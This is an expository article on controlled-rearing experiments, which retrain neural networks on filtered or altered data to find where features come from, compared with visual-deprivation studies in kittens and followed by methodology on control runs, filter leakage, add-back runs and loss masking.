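# Controlled-rearing experiments on neural networks: retraining on altered data to find where features come from

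## What retraining on altered data can show

In a controlled-rearing experiment, researchers train a neural network from scratch on deliberately altered data and compare it with one trained on the original data, to see whether a particular ability or part of the network's inner workings still forms. The name comes from studies in which biologists raise animals without a particular kind of experience. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, applied the method to language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text.

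In the sentence "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", the verb must agree with the singular "sketch", not the plural "lights" next to it. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) took about three million sentences from English Wikipedia and deleted every one in which an automatic parser found a subject like this, a noun followed by a prepositional phrase. This removed 18.5% of the sentences. They trained language models on the full text and on the filtered text, then tested them on pairs such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear". A model passes a pair when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would pass half of them. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, passed 82% of the pairs after training on the full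 text and 74% after training on the filtered text, so they mostly got agreement right even in a kind of sentence that the filter had removed.

### From data to weights

A neural network turns input into output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network a batch of text, measures how badly the network predicted each next word, and works out for every weight which small change would have made the predictions better. It makes those changes and goes on to the next batch. In its simplest form the rule is

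new weights = old weights − η × ∇L

where L is the prediction error on the current batch, ∇L is the list of slopes that give how L changes with each weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A **seed** is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order in which the batches come.

A network's finished weights are its starting weights plus a very large number of small changes made during training. Each change depended on the weights at that moment, and therefore on all the text that came before. Nobody can tell from the finished weights what one sentence, or one kind of sentence, contributed.

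With effort, people can identify some of what a network computes. A **feature** is a property of the input, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, that the network represents in a single unit or in a direction across many units. A **circuit** is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes a circuit of fewer than a hundred components, found by Marks and colleagues, that accounts for much of a small language model's subject–verb agreement. Early layers detect the number of the main subject. Other components detect the start of an intervening phrase, and the circuit carries the subject's number to the end of that phrase, where the last layers use it to favour the matching verb form.

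A circuit diagram can be a good explanation of how a model could handle "A sketch of lights doesn't", but it doesn't show where the circuit came from. A network trained on thousands of such sentences and a network trained on none could end up with the same circuit.

### Watching, disabling and retraining

The easiest evidence to gather comes from observing a trained network. Researchers can test its behaviour on chosen sentences, or train a second, smaller model (a probe) to predict a property such as grammatical number from the network's internal activity. Millière stresses that probing is correlational. The network may contain the information without using it, or the probe may have learned the property from surface cues by itself.

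Disabling something while the network runs avoids this problem. Lasri and colleagues, in work that Millière reviews, erased the information about grammatical number from the internal states of the language model BERT, and its accuracy on verb agreement fell, so BERT does use that information. But the experiment doesn't show where the information came from, because BERT could depend entirely on its number feature no matter which sentences had produced it. Testing a claim about the data requires changing the data and training again, which takes far more computation.

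Another weakness of run-time interventions is that they can create inputs unlike those in training, and the network may respond to these arbitrarily because training never adjusted its weights for them. If a network has always received video with faces in it and its accuracy falls when someone covers the faces with grey rectangles, the score alone can't show whether the network relied on the faces or is reacting to the unfamiliar rectangles.

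### Masking against retraining in a sign-language model

Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* and used both methods on it. American Sign Language expresses grammar with the face and body as well as the hands. For example, signers lower their eyebrows in a question with "who" or "when" and raise them in a conditional. They used a model that translates signing into English and takes the face, each hand and body posture as separate inputs, which makes it easy to remove one.

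The test used 1,275 videos, each paired with two English sentences that differ in one point, such as "When did father arrive home?" and "How did father arrive home?". The model passes if, given the video, it assigns lower surprisal to the correct translation than to the wrong one. Karabüklü and colleagues first masked channels in the original model at run time, in eight combinations. For two of these combinations (no face, and hands alone), they then retrained the video-reading part of the model with those channels missing and fine-tuned the whole translator again. They tested the retrained models on videos with the same channels missing.

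| Phenomenon (number of videos) | All channels | No face, masked at run time | No face, retrained | Hands alone, masked at run time | Hands alone, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers (119) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Fingerspelling (170) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Negative sentences (104) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Wh-questions (123) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
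| Conditionals, hands and brows (155) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Conditionals, face and body only (50) | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

Chance is 0.50 throughout. For numbers, masking the face lowers performance by ten points, and retraining without the face lowers it by eleven. The drop evidently comes from losing useful information, perhaps the mouth movements that signers sometimes add to tell similar signs apart, rather than from the grey patches themselves. The results for fingerspelling are similar. Since retraining brought no consistent improvement over masking, Karabüklü and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between training and test inputs does not explain their run-time results.

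For wh-questions and conditionals, however, masking the face and retraining without it give very different results. On wh-questions, accuracy drops almost to chance when the model is retrained without the face but doesn't change when the face is only masked, so masking alone would suggest that the model doesn't use the face. One possible reading is that the face helps the network learn the question signs during training, even though the trained network can recognize them from the hands. On conditionals the difference is reversed, and the model retrained without faces is more accurate than the original with all its channels.

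The strangest result is in the last row. Only the face and body mark the conditional in those videos, so a model that sees only hands should be guessing. The retrained model is, but the masked one scores 0.76. The wrong translations in this test replace "if" with "when", so a model biased toward "if" would score well without using the video. The same model has a strong bias of this kind elsewhere: it favors statements over yes/no questions so heavily that it passes fewer than one in ten of the pairs where the question is correct. Such a bias could easily change from one training run to another. Karabüklü and colleagues don't explain the differences, and they report one accuracy for each training condition, with no spread over seeds. It is therefore unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the missing channels and how much from random variation between training runs.

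### The quantity to estimate

The effect of an alteration is therefore best defined over many possible runs:

Δ = E[Y | altered data] − E[Y | original data]

Y is whatever the researchers measure on one finished network, such as the share of sentence pairs it passes or the strength of a feature. The bar means "for networks trained on". E is the average of Y over all possible seeds, with the architecture, the training procedure and the test held fixed. Δ is the average difference in Y that altering the data makes. A **reference run** is a training run on the unaltered data with everything else the same, and the mean of Y over several reference runs estimates the second term.

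Research on memorization uses a quantity of the same form. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines the memorization of a text as the expected performance on it of models trained with the text, minus the expected performance of models trained without it. These expectations also average over random subsets of the training data, as *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) explains. In a controlled-rearing experiment, the researchers choose the altered dataset, so the average is only over the randomness of training.

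*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) describes the difficulty in terms of causal inference. For an existing model, only one of the two outcomes has been observed, so researchers have to estimate the counterfactual one. Retraining lets them observe it, but a single observation is weak evidence. *TRAP* (2026) shows that, when data is split at random, comparing one model trained with a text to one trained without it gives an estimate that is correct on average but noisy. Using the same seed for both models helps only partly. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) give their full and filtered models the same starting weights, but the models still go through their data in different orders.

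Patil and colleagues trained 160 models, using five seeds for each combination of two architectures and sixteen corpora (the original and fifteen filtered versions). Because deleting sentences shrinks a corpus, they cut all sixteen to 2.4 million lines. For the agreement pairs in the opening example, they estimate Δ at −7.92 percentage points for Transformers and −23.22 points for LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. Both types were trained on the same filtered text and had nearly the same number of weights, so Δ depends on the kind of learner as well as the dataset. Training only the LSTMs might have led to the conclusion that models in general depend heavily on the deleted sentences.

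### Direct and indirect evidence

**Direct evidence** for a construction, category or regularity is the training examples that contain it, while **indirect evidence** is examples that lack it but from which a network can still learn it. In the agreement experiment, the deleted sentences were the direct evidence. The filtered text still had sentences like "The sketch doesn't appear", where the verb agrees with its subject, and "She bought a sketch of lights", where the noun with the attached phrase is the object. A network could combine the two to learn agreement for subjects with attached phrases. Transformers trained on the filtered text kept about three quarters of their margin over guessing, which Patil and colleagues attribute to indirect evidence of this sort.

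Part of the drop could come from unfamiliarity alone, since the filtered models were trained without such subjects. Patil and colleagues did check how predictable the grammatical test sentences were across all their filters. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each word, averaged 50.4 for the full Transformers and 52.6 for the filtered ones. The difference is small, but the two averages cover different mixes of sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues also ask whether results like these reflect real generalization or only leftover pairings of neighbouring words, which could keep accuracy modestly above chance after filtering even if the models had learned no rule.

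What counts as direct evidence depends on the hypothesis. For English question formation, *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) counts a sentence as direct evidence if it is a question whose subject has a relative clause, as in "Is the boy who is smiling happy?". Simpler questions stay in the training text, as do statements with such a clause. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) filters out the direct evidence, then ranks the remaining sentences by influence function, an estimate of how much each training example affects the model's behavior. It treats the top 60,000 as the indirect evidence. Retraining without them lowered accuracy more than retraining without a matched random group, for all 15 grammatical phenomena and all five models in the study.

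Retraining can also test whether indirect evidence counts against a form. Some linguists think children learn not to say "she laughed me" from often hearing "she made me laugh". Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) tested this idea in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, using models trained on conversations between children and their caregivers. For one verb at a time, they removed either the "made me laugh" sentences or the same number of other sentences with that verb. Without the "made me laugh" sentences, "she laughed me" became less probable, so for these models those sentences had been evidence in its favour. If the linguists' idea held for these models, it would have become more probable.

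## What deprivation experiments on animals showed

Biologists asked where features come from long before researchers filtered training data for neural networks. An adult cat's brain has cells that respond to edges at particular angles, but recordings from those cells can't show whether the cat was born with these responses or acquired them by seeing edges. From the early 1960s, researchers tried to find out by restricting what young animals saw and then examining their brains.

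Most of this work concerned the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes. A researcher lowers a fine electrode into the cortex of an anaesthetized animal, moves bars of light in front of its eyes, and notes which bars make the nearby cell fire. In a normal cat, nearly every cell there is selective for orientation, meaning it fires for bars at one angle but not at others. Most cells also respond to both eyes, often more strongly to one than to the other.

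### Closing one eye

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut and left the other open. The closed lid let light through but blocked the shapes of objects. Wiesel (1981), in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, explains that the open eye was the control, since it belonged to the same animal at the same age and sent signals to the same piece of cortex.

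Normally, each eye can influence about 85% of the cells. *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1970) reports that an eye kept closed for the first three months of life could influence only about 7%. Later work on monkeys found that cells in the relay station between eye and cortex had shrunk but still responded briskly to the deprived eye, so the fault had to lie in their connections to the cortex. Wiesel's group traced those connections and found that fibres serving the open eye had taken over much of the space normally occupied by fibres serving the closed eye.

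When Hubel and Wiesel closed both eyes from birth, more than half of the cortical cells still responded to both, according to the review *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*. An eye deprived of patterned input kept far fewer connections when the other eye received it. Hubel and Wiesel also covered the two eyes in turn, so that both got plenty of experience but never at the same time, and nearly all the cells ended up responding to only one eye. These results led them to propose that the eyes compete for cortical cells. For retraining experiments on neural networks, this implies that the effect of removing some data can depend heavily on what data remains.

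The effect of eye closure also depends on age. Kittens become susceptible suddenly near the start of the fourth week, stay highly susceptible until the sixth to eighth week, and are no longer susceptible by around the end of the third month. Hubel and Wiesel called this the critical period. When susceptibility is highest, six days of closure do about as much damage as three months of closure from birth. More than a year of closure in an adult cat had no detectable effect.

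Reopening the deprived eye led to surprisingly little recovery. Wiesel describes a monkey that had one eye closed from day 21 to day 30 and then lived for four years with both eyes open. It slowly regained some use of the eye, but most of its cortical cells still didn't respond to that eye. Closing the good eye when reopening the deprived one worked much better, if it was done early enough. A swap at three weeks made nearly all the cells switch to the eye that had first been shut, while a swap at one year had no effect.

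Hubel and Wiesel had also recorded from very young kittens with no visual experience, and found that many cells already responded to both eyes. The 7% figure therefore means that connections from the closed eye had existed and then stopped working. Someone who examined only the grown cats could easily have concluded that those connections need experience to form. The equivalent precaution with a network is to save copies throughout training, because a feature missing at the end may have formed and then disappeared.

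### Kittens raised among stripes

Eye closure deprives an entire eye of input. Around 1970, two groups restricted input more selectively, which is closer to removing one grammatical construction from a text. Hirsch and Spinelli raised kittens that saw vertical stripes with one eye and horizontal stripes with the other. In *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment*, Blakemore and Cooper (1970) report that in these kittens, all 21 cells with elongated receptive fields (the patch of the visual scene that a cell responds to) responded to only one eye, and all but one matched the orientation that eye had seen.

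Blakemore and Cooper kept two kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day inside a cylinder painted with stripes of a single orientation. The kittens spent almost 300 hours there in their first five months. Blakemore and Mitchell (1973) report in *Environmental Modification of the Visual Cortex and the Neural Basis of Learning* that neither animal had any cortical cells tuned to the orientation perpendicular to its stripes, and that almost all the cells preferred angles within 45 degrees of the stripes. By the mid-1970s the finding was in most psychology textbooks.

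Michael Stryker, then a graduate student at MIT, wanted to build on this work. Stryker (2020) recalls in a memoir showing stripes to anaesthetized cats for 36 to 48 hours at a time and mapping the preferences of a few cells by hand, as everyone did then. The cells seemed to shift slightly toward the stripes, but Stryker's adviser threw the manuscript in the bin. When a computer chose the bars at random and counted the responses, the shift disappeared. Stryker now attributes the first result to wishful thinking.

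Stryker and Helen Sherk then copied the striped cylinders and the rearing procedure as closely as the published descriptions allowed, and in 1975 they reported no effect. They had changed the measurement in two ways, by using the computer and by changing the path of the electrode. Cells with the same preferred orientation sit together in columns, so an electrode that runs down a single column meets one cell after another with the same preference, which a researcher could mistake for an effect of rearing. Stryker and Sherk therefore angled their electrodes across the columns. A similar problem arises in network experiments, where testing one trained model on a thousand sentences gives a thousand measurements of a single training run.

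Their failure to replicate didn't settle the matter, because the kittens might have behaved differently in the two laboratories. Sherk pointed out that a cat sees many orientations if it looks up or down inside a striped cylinder. The two sides agreed that Blakemore's laboratory in Cambridge would raise the kittens, and Stryker and Sherk would record from them at MIT without knowing which stripes each had seen. When Stryker and Sherk phoned to ask which stripes they were, Blakemore wanted to hear the results first. The cells recorded in every animal had a slight bias toward some orientation, as any small sample will, and Stryker feared that people would take a chance match for a weak confirmation. A neutral colleague, Emilio Bizzi, arranged for both sets of records to be held in escrow before anyone compared them. The biases ran slightly against the orientation of the stripes.

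This is one party's account of a bitter quarrel, written more than four decades later. In their biographical memoir *Colin Brian Blakemore*, however, Molnár and Parker write that the response was sceptical at first and that Sengpiel and colleagues robustly reproduced the finding in 1999.

Sengpiel's group used optical imaging, which photographs the surface of the cortex while the animal looks at moving stripes. Active regions show up dark, and one picture covers several millimetres, so nobody has to choose where to put an electrode. The kittens spent 75 to 120 hours in a striped cylinder between about two and a half and six weeks of age, wearing ruffs that hid their own bodies from view. The cortical area devoted to the orientation they had seen was roughly 60% larger, according to Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*.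 Other orientations still had some cortical area devoted to them.

"Robust reproduction" is therefore too strong a description. The 1999 study confirmed that stripes have an effect and in which direction, but not the original claim that cells for the unseen orientation had vanished. Hunt and colleagues suggest that the early studies disagreed because they used different methods, ages and lengths of exposure, and because some may have sampled cells badly. Later experiments by Tanaka and colleagues fit this explanation. When animals wore goggles with cylindrical lenses, which they could not look around, the experienced orientation took up three to six times its normal share. More time in the dark weakened the effect.

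### Retuned cells or surviving cells

Even an undisputed effect of stripes would have two possible explanations. Experience might set a cell's preference, so that a cell that would have preferred vertical bars comes to prefer horizontal ones. Or cells might start with preferences and lose them if nothing in the environment matches. In both cases, most cells still selective in the adult would prefer the orientation of the stripes.

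Blakemore and Mitchell argued for instruction because the kittens exposed to stripes had no silent regions of cortex and no signs of degeneration. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a cell can lose its selectivity without falling silent.

Stryker and Sherk produced better evidence in a study with Hirsch and Audie Leventhal that used goggles instead of cylinders. *Physiological consequences for the cat's visual cortex* (1978) covers nine cats that saw only horizontal or vertical lines. The group used automated tests to measure cells at regular intervals along each electrode's path, and did not know during the recording what each cat had seen. This time rearing had a clear effect. The selective cells mostly preferred the orientation the cat had seen, but there were few of them, and in places stretches of cells with no preference interrupted the normal orderly sequence of preferred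 angles.

Stryker recalls that about one sixth of the cells were selective in cats that had seen one orientation, and about one third in cats that had seen two. These are the proportions we would expect if the cells' preferences start out evenly spread over 180 degrees and each orientation seen preserves the cells within a band about 30 degrees wide. If seeing lines could retune any cell, a single orientation should have been enough to make cells selective throughout the cortex.

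The survival explanation also fits Sherk and Stryker's finding that nearly all the cells were already selective in very young kittens that had never seen anything. But the 1978 report does not rule out that experience changed the preferences of some cells, and the 1999 images make this more likely. Hunt and colleagues note that the images showed no difference in selectivity between experienced and unexperienced orientations. If the area preferring the experienced orientations had grown only because other cells dropped out, the rest of the cortex should have looked less selective. The most reasonable reading is that cats begin with selective cells, that harsh deprivation destroys much of this selectivity, and that experience can also retune some cells.

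### The same upbringing for a learning program

Hunt and colleagues also ran the comparison in software. They trained three kinds of learning program on pairs of image patches, one for each eye, and filtered the images to imitate six ways of raising a cat. All three programs learn a sparse code, in which only a few of many units respond strongly to any one patch. When trained on ordinary images, their units become edge detectors much like the cells in a cat's cortex, even though nobody builds in a definition of an edge.

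The table compares findings that Hunt and colleagues collected from the animal literature with the results of one of their three programs. "One-eyed" means responding to only one eye.

| Rearing condition | Cats | Program |
|---|---|---|
| One eye closed | 7% of cells respond to the closed eye | No unit responds more strongly to the closed eye |
| Eyes covered in turn | 91% of cells one-eyed | 89% of units one-eyed, against 17% on normal images |
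| Horizontal lines for one eye, vertical for the other | 25–35% of cells respond to both eyes, against 85% normally | 31% of units one-eyed, against 17% on normal images |
| One eye closed for most of the day | Normal sharpness of vision with about 30% two-eyed experience | Both eyes equally represented with 40% two-eyed input |

The program matched the cats well when the eyes were covered in turn, but only roughly for crossed orientations, where its units changed much less than the cats' cells. In the stripe condition, the orientation seen during rearing was overrepresented in both the programs and the cats. The size of the programs' changes depended on how strongly the filter suppressed the other angles, which may be another reason the cat laboratories disagreed.

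In the last row, half an hour a day with both eyes open, against six and a half hours with one eye covered, was enough to preserve moderately sharp vision in a kitten's deprived eye. In the program, 10% two-eyed input restored a substantial response to the closed eye. **Leakage**, direct evidence that stays in the data because a filter missed it, could therefore preserve a feature even when the filter catches nine examples in ten. The stripe simulation had a similar weakness, because Hunt and colleagues mixed in 10% normal images to keep training stable. Many units for vertical edges remained after training on horizontal ones, but the normal images or the square grid of pixels may have produced them, so they are poor evidence that vertical edges were unnecessary.

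Results from these programs can't settle whether instruction or survival explains the animal findings. All of the programs' edge detectors come from training, whereas a kitten has most of its own before it sees anything, so the two can produce similar results through different processes. The agreement is also weak evidence about which learning rule a cat's brain follows, because three different algorithms reproduced the animal findings about equally well, with one clear exception in the part-time closure condition.

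### Where the parallel fails

In some respects, networks are much better subjects than animals. Nobody in the stripe dispute knew exactly what any kitten had looked at, and the transatlantic exercise was an attempt to work around that. With a network, a researcher can store every training example in order and rerun the training from the same seed with one thing changed. The researcher can also easily save the network at a hundred points during training, while a recording session shows one animal at one age.

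Raising a kitten in the dark removes visual experience but not all the activity from which its brain might learn, because the retina is active even before the eyes open. Stryker found that blocking this activity with a nerve poison stopped the two eyes' inputs from separating into their usual territories in the cortex. In another experiment, Stryker blocked the natural activity and stimulated the optic nerves electrically. The territories formed when the two nerves fired in turn but not when they fired together. Stryker presented these results only in preliminary form, but they suggest that the brain can organize itself using patterns it generates. A network trained from scratch on text has no comparable source of input unless someone adds one.

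Kittens and networks differ even more in their starting points. A kitten is born with a brain shaped by evolution, so a feature that appears without experience may be inherited. A network usually starts from random weights. If it develops a feature even though researchers removed all the direct evidence for it from the training data, the feature must come from the remaining data, the architecture or the training procedure, all of which the researchers can vary.

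Cats and networks also learn by different rules. The weight updates described earlier follow the slope of a prediction error, and nothing in that rule ends a sensitive period at a set time, as happens in cats at three months. A network may still be more sensitive to early data than to late data, but the cat results can't establish whether it is. Testing this requires withholding the same examples only at the beginning of training in some runs and only at the end in others, and restoring them after a delay in further runs, much as Hubel and Wiesel closed and reopened eyes at different ages.

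## Choosing the alteration and its controls

Any alteration to a training set changes more than the thing under study. If researchers delete every sentence with a subject like "a sketch of lights", the network has less text to learn from. The remaining sentences are probably shorter on average, because attached phrases like "of lights" make sentences longer, and they may cover slightly different topics. Any of these side effects could make the network worse at subject-verb agreement.

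A **control run** is a training run on data altered to the same extent, but in a way that should not matter for the hypothesis. Comparing the altered run with it isolates the effect of the content:

Δ_content = E[Y | altered data] − E[Y | control data]

The difference between the altered run and the reference run still gives the total effect of the alteration, including its side effects. A good control reproduces those side effects, which depend on the kind of alteration.

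### Deleting text

Deletion tests whether a network can learn something without direct evidence for it. Its most obvious side effect is a smaller dataset, which researchers can often correct. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. Misra and Mahowald instead repeated some of the remaining sentences until the training data had as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as before.

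Restoring the volume doesn't correct for changes in length or vocabulary. The usual control for these is **matched random removal**, which deletes the same number of other sentences that resemble the targeted ones in every respect except the one under study. For each of the 60,000 sentences to be tested, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* found unused sentences of the same length and picked at random from the ten closest in average word frequency.

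Another control removed the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test sentences. This did less damage than removing the group under test, so shared words alone can't explain the result. A further check tested each retrained model on all 15 grammatical phenomena. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon typically lowered accuracy by 11.4 points on that phenomenon and by 0.3 points on any other, whereas a general loss of quality would have lowered accuracy on all of them.

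A control can match the alteration too closely. If the deleted sentences are all questions and the control deletes only other questions, the control may also remove indirect evidence, and the comparison will then understate the effect.

In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), researchers took the training text for each of ten children and removed either the child's own utterances or the same amount of randomly chosen speech. Models trained without the child's speech needed 9.76 bits per word to encode unseen text, against 9.50 after random removal (lower is better), and they did worse for all ten children. On two grammar tests, the conditions differed by less than a quarter of a percentage point. The child's speech therefore helped the models predict words more than the same amount of randomly chosen speech did, but it had no detectable extra benefit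 for grammar.

Deleting parts of a document can also break the context. A pronoun may lose the name it referred to, so the network trains on text that makes less sense. For *Pretraining a Japanese-Only Large Language Model for Studying Second Language Acquisition* (2026), Matta, Huang and colleagues deleted lines containing too much English from a Japanese web corpus. If this removed more than 5% of a document's lines, they discarded the whole document, because the gaps might have damaged it. This protected the context but removed much more text. With filters for other languages added, the corpus shrank from 592 billion tokens to 376 billion. Researchers who prefer to keep damaged documents can run a control that cuts random lines from similar documents in the same pattern. The problem doesn't arise in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, where the models read separate sentences in shuffled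 order.

### Replacing, reweighting and rebuilding text

Replacing a construction preserves the amount of text and most of the context. It tests whether the network needs that particular form, but the replacement may be unnatural and have effects of its own. Misra and Mahowald studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", and in one version of their corpus they changed these to "five beautiful a days". Models trained on that version did about four points worse on the normal phrase than models trained with the phrase deleted. This could be chance, since each result averages only three runs, but it could also mean that the models learned something false from the scrambled phrases. A control run with a harmless replacement, such as "five beautiful days", would help distinguish these explanations.

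Changing how often something occurs tests how much evidence a network needs. Variety is a possible confound, because copying a sentence ten times raises the count without adding new examples. A suitable control holds the count fixed and varies how much the examples differ. Misra and Mahowald did this with two sets of 1,224 sentences, and models usually learned the construction under study better from the more varied set. Changing frequencies can also require deleting a lot of text. In their corpus, adjectives followed "a" or "an" 14.6 times as often as numerals did, and equalizing the two affected 571,874 utterances, over 200 times as many as contained the construction itself. They therefore ran a control that removed the same number of tokens at random from the unrelated text.

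Researchers can also transform every example, for instance by reversing the word order of each sentence or painting over every photograph with a new texture. This tests whether a feature comes from a regularity that runs through the whole dataset. The main confound is task difficulty, because if the transformed data is harder to predict, a feature may be missing only because the network has learned less overall. The control is a different transformation that preserves the regularity and makes the data about equally hard to predict. Researchers can check the difficulty by comparing the final prediction error on unseen data of each kind.

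Building the data from scratch gives the most control. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) explains why this appeals to linguists studying how a grammatical property affects learning: corpora of real languages also differ in source, size and vocabulary. An artificial language can vary the property alone. However, its designer usually also decides how common each word and construction is and which nouns go with which verbs, and a result may depend on those choices. One control is a second artificial corpus with the same words and frequencies but without the property. To test whether the designer's choices matter, researchers need to repeat both runs with different frequencies, preferably taken from real text.

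### Settings tuned to the original data

Researchers usually choose the size of the training steps, the number of passes through the data and similar settings to suit the original dataset. If they reuse these settings on altered data, the altered run may do worse only because the settings no longer fit. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) shows that ten passes through a strictly filtered dataset could beat one pass through a dataset ten times larger, but only with an adjusted training recipe.

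Matta and colleagues compared their Japanese-only model with a multilingual one after each had been trained on 100 billion tokens. One model's training was planned to cover 376 billion tokens and the other's 2.1 trillion. The step size normally shrinks over the planned length of training, so the models were at very different points in their schedules. The Japanese-only model also used batches twice as large. The multilingual model is therefore not a strict reference run, and small differences between the two could come from these settings.

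When the alteration is small, it is simplest to hold everything else fixed. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* removes about 2.5% of the text and keeps the starting weights, data order and settings of the reference run. When an alteration removes a third of the data or changes all of it, researchers should either tune the settings separately for each dataset, with equal effort, or show that the result holds for several step sizes.

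### How much a filter misses

Two numbers describe the quality of a filter:

precision = target cases deleted / all cases deleted

recall = target cases deleted / all target cases in the data

Low precision means that the filter removes a lot of innocent text, which makes a matched control more important. Low recall means leakage.

Suppose a construction occurs 10,000 times in a corpus. A filter with 98% recall deletes 9,800 of these cases and leaves 200. If its precision is 80%, it deletes 12,250 sentences in total, 2,450 of them by mistake. A network trained for 20 passes over the remaining text will still be exposed to the construction 4,000 times. The researchers can therefore say that they removed 98% of the direct evidence, but not that the network was never exposed to the construction.

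Measuring precision is easy, because people can read a random sample of the deleted sentences and count the mistakes. Recall is much harder to measure for anything rare. If 200 cases remain among three million sentences, a random sample of 1,000 sentences has a more than 90% chance of containing none of them. Misra and Mahowald solved this with a second, very broad search that returned nearly every possible case along with many false matches. They labelled examples from the results by hand and improved their filter until it caught 17 of the 18 real cases in the final set, missing only one that contained a typing error.

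Eighteen is a small number, however, so the 95% confidence interval for the recall is wide, from about 73% to nearly 100%. Their filter found 2,448 cases. If its recall were 73%, it would have missed about 900 more, whereas they assumed 300 missed cases in their robustness test.

Many experiments have no such audit. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes the text in the filtered-corpus experiments of Patil and colleagues as "systematically purged of the evaluation targets". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* reuses those filters and says that they may leak, though probably not much, because they tend to delete too much. Some filters also target a construction only when it contains words from the test. For example, "those products" can stay in the text because "products" is not on the list of test nouns, even though the phrase shows the same agreement as the deleted ones. A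 filter's accuracy also depends on the software it uses. The filter for passives marked 4.30% of the corpus instead of 2.67% with a newer version of the parser and a small change in how the researchers prepared sentences.

An audit needs to test the filter on the kind of text it will be used on in practice. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents that a language model had written. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), against 0.94 for the runner-up. Yet adding the best classifier as a second step after the runner-up made the filter worse, and models trained on the filtered data showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

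### Adding known cases back

A leakage estimate gives only the number of cases left in the text, so researchers need an **add-back run** to test whether 200 are enough to matter. They restore a known number of deleted cases to the altered text, replacing ordinary sentences so that the volume stays the same. In the example, restoring 200 cases brings the total to 400, and restoring 800 brings it to 1,000. If performance rises steadily from 200 to 400 to 1,000 cases, small numbers of cases clearly affect learning, so the 200 leaked ones probably helped too.

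A flat result could mean that a few hundred cases have no effect, or that the first 200 already had all the effect such cases can have. Telling these apart requires a run with fewer than 200 cases. To get one, researchers could use a much broader filter that removes nearly all the leaked cases along with many other sentences, with its own matched random removal as a control. If the broad search from the audit returns only a few thousand candidates, people could also read them all and delete the real cases by hand.

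It is also worth restoring both typical cases and cases like those the filter misses. The missed cases are often unusual, perhaps because of a spelling mistake or a parsing error, and the network may learn less from them than from typical ones.

Misra and Mahowald tested leakage indirectly by replacing 300 of the "a beautiful five days" phrases with a scrambled version and checking whether the models learned the scrambled order. The models hardly changed, which suggests that 300 stray examples don't have much effect. But the corpus still contained more than 2,000 phrases in the normal order, and little else in English supports the scrambled one. Three hundred normal phrases might well have more influence in a corpus that has no others but plenty of indirect evidence for them. An add-back run would measure that influence directly.

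### Dropping documents, removing tokens or masking their loss

Instead of deleting text, researchers can keep it in the training data and leave chosen tokens out of the prediction error. With this method, called loss masking, the network still receives those tokens as context for later words but is never trained to predict them. This tests whether the network needs that training or can learn from the tokens as context alone. To study copying, for instance, researchers mask tokens that the network could have copied from earlier in the same text. Masking also reduces the number of predictions the network is trained on, so the control is to mask the same number of other tokens, in stretches of the same length.

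Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared masking with two kinds of deletion. They tried to stop language models from learning medicine without harming their knowledge of biology, as a stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. Their classifiers marked medical text in a large collection of educational web pages, and they used the labels in three ways:

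- In document filtering, they dropped every page that the classifier judged to be medical.
- In token removal, they put a placeholder where each medical token had stood and didn't train the network to predict it.
- In loss masking, they left the medical tokens in place but excluded them from the prediction error.

They measured the effect as a **compute slowdown**. Suppose that a model trained on filtered data with an amount of computation C_filtered reaches a certain prediction error on medical papers. From a series of models trained on unfiltered data, one can estimate the amount C_unfiltered that would have been enough to reach the same error. Then

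compute slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model used 30 times as much computation as an ordinary model that predicts medical text equally badly. (Rathi and Radford's formula has the fraction the other way up, but they quote the results in this form.)

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes: 61, 113, 224 and 521 million weights, and 1.03 and 1.8 billion. Filtering tokens slowed the learning of medicine more than filtering documents at every size, and the slowdown from both methods grew with model size. They give specific factors only for the largest model, where document filtering slowed learning about 30-fold and token removal slowed it over 7,000-fold.

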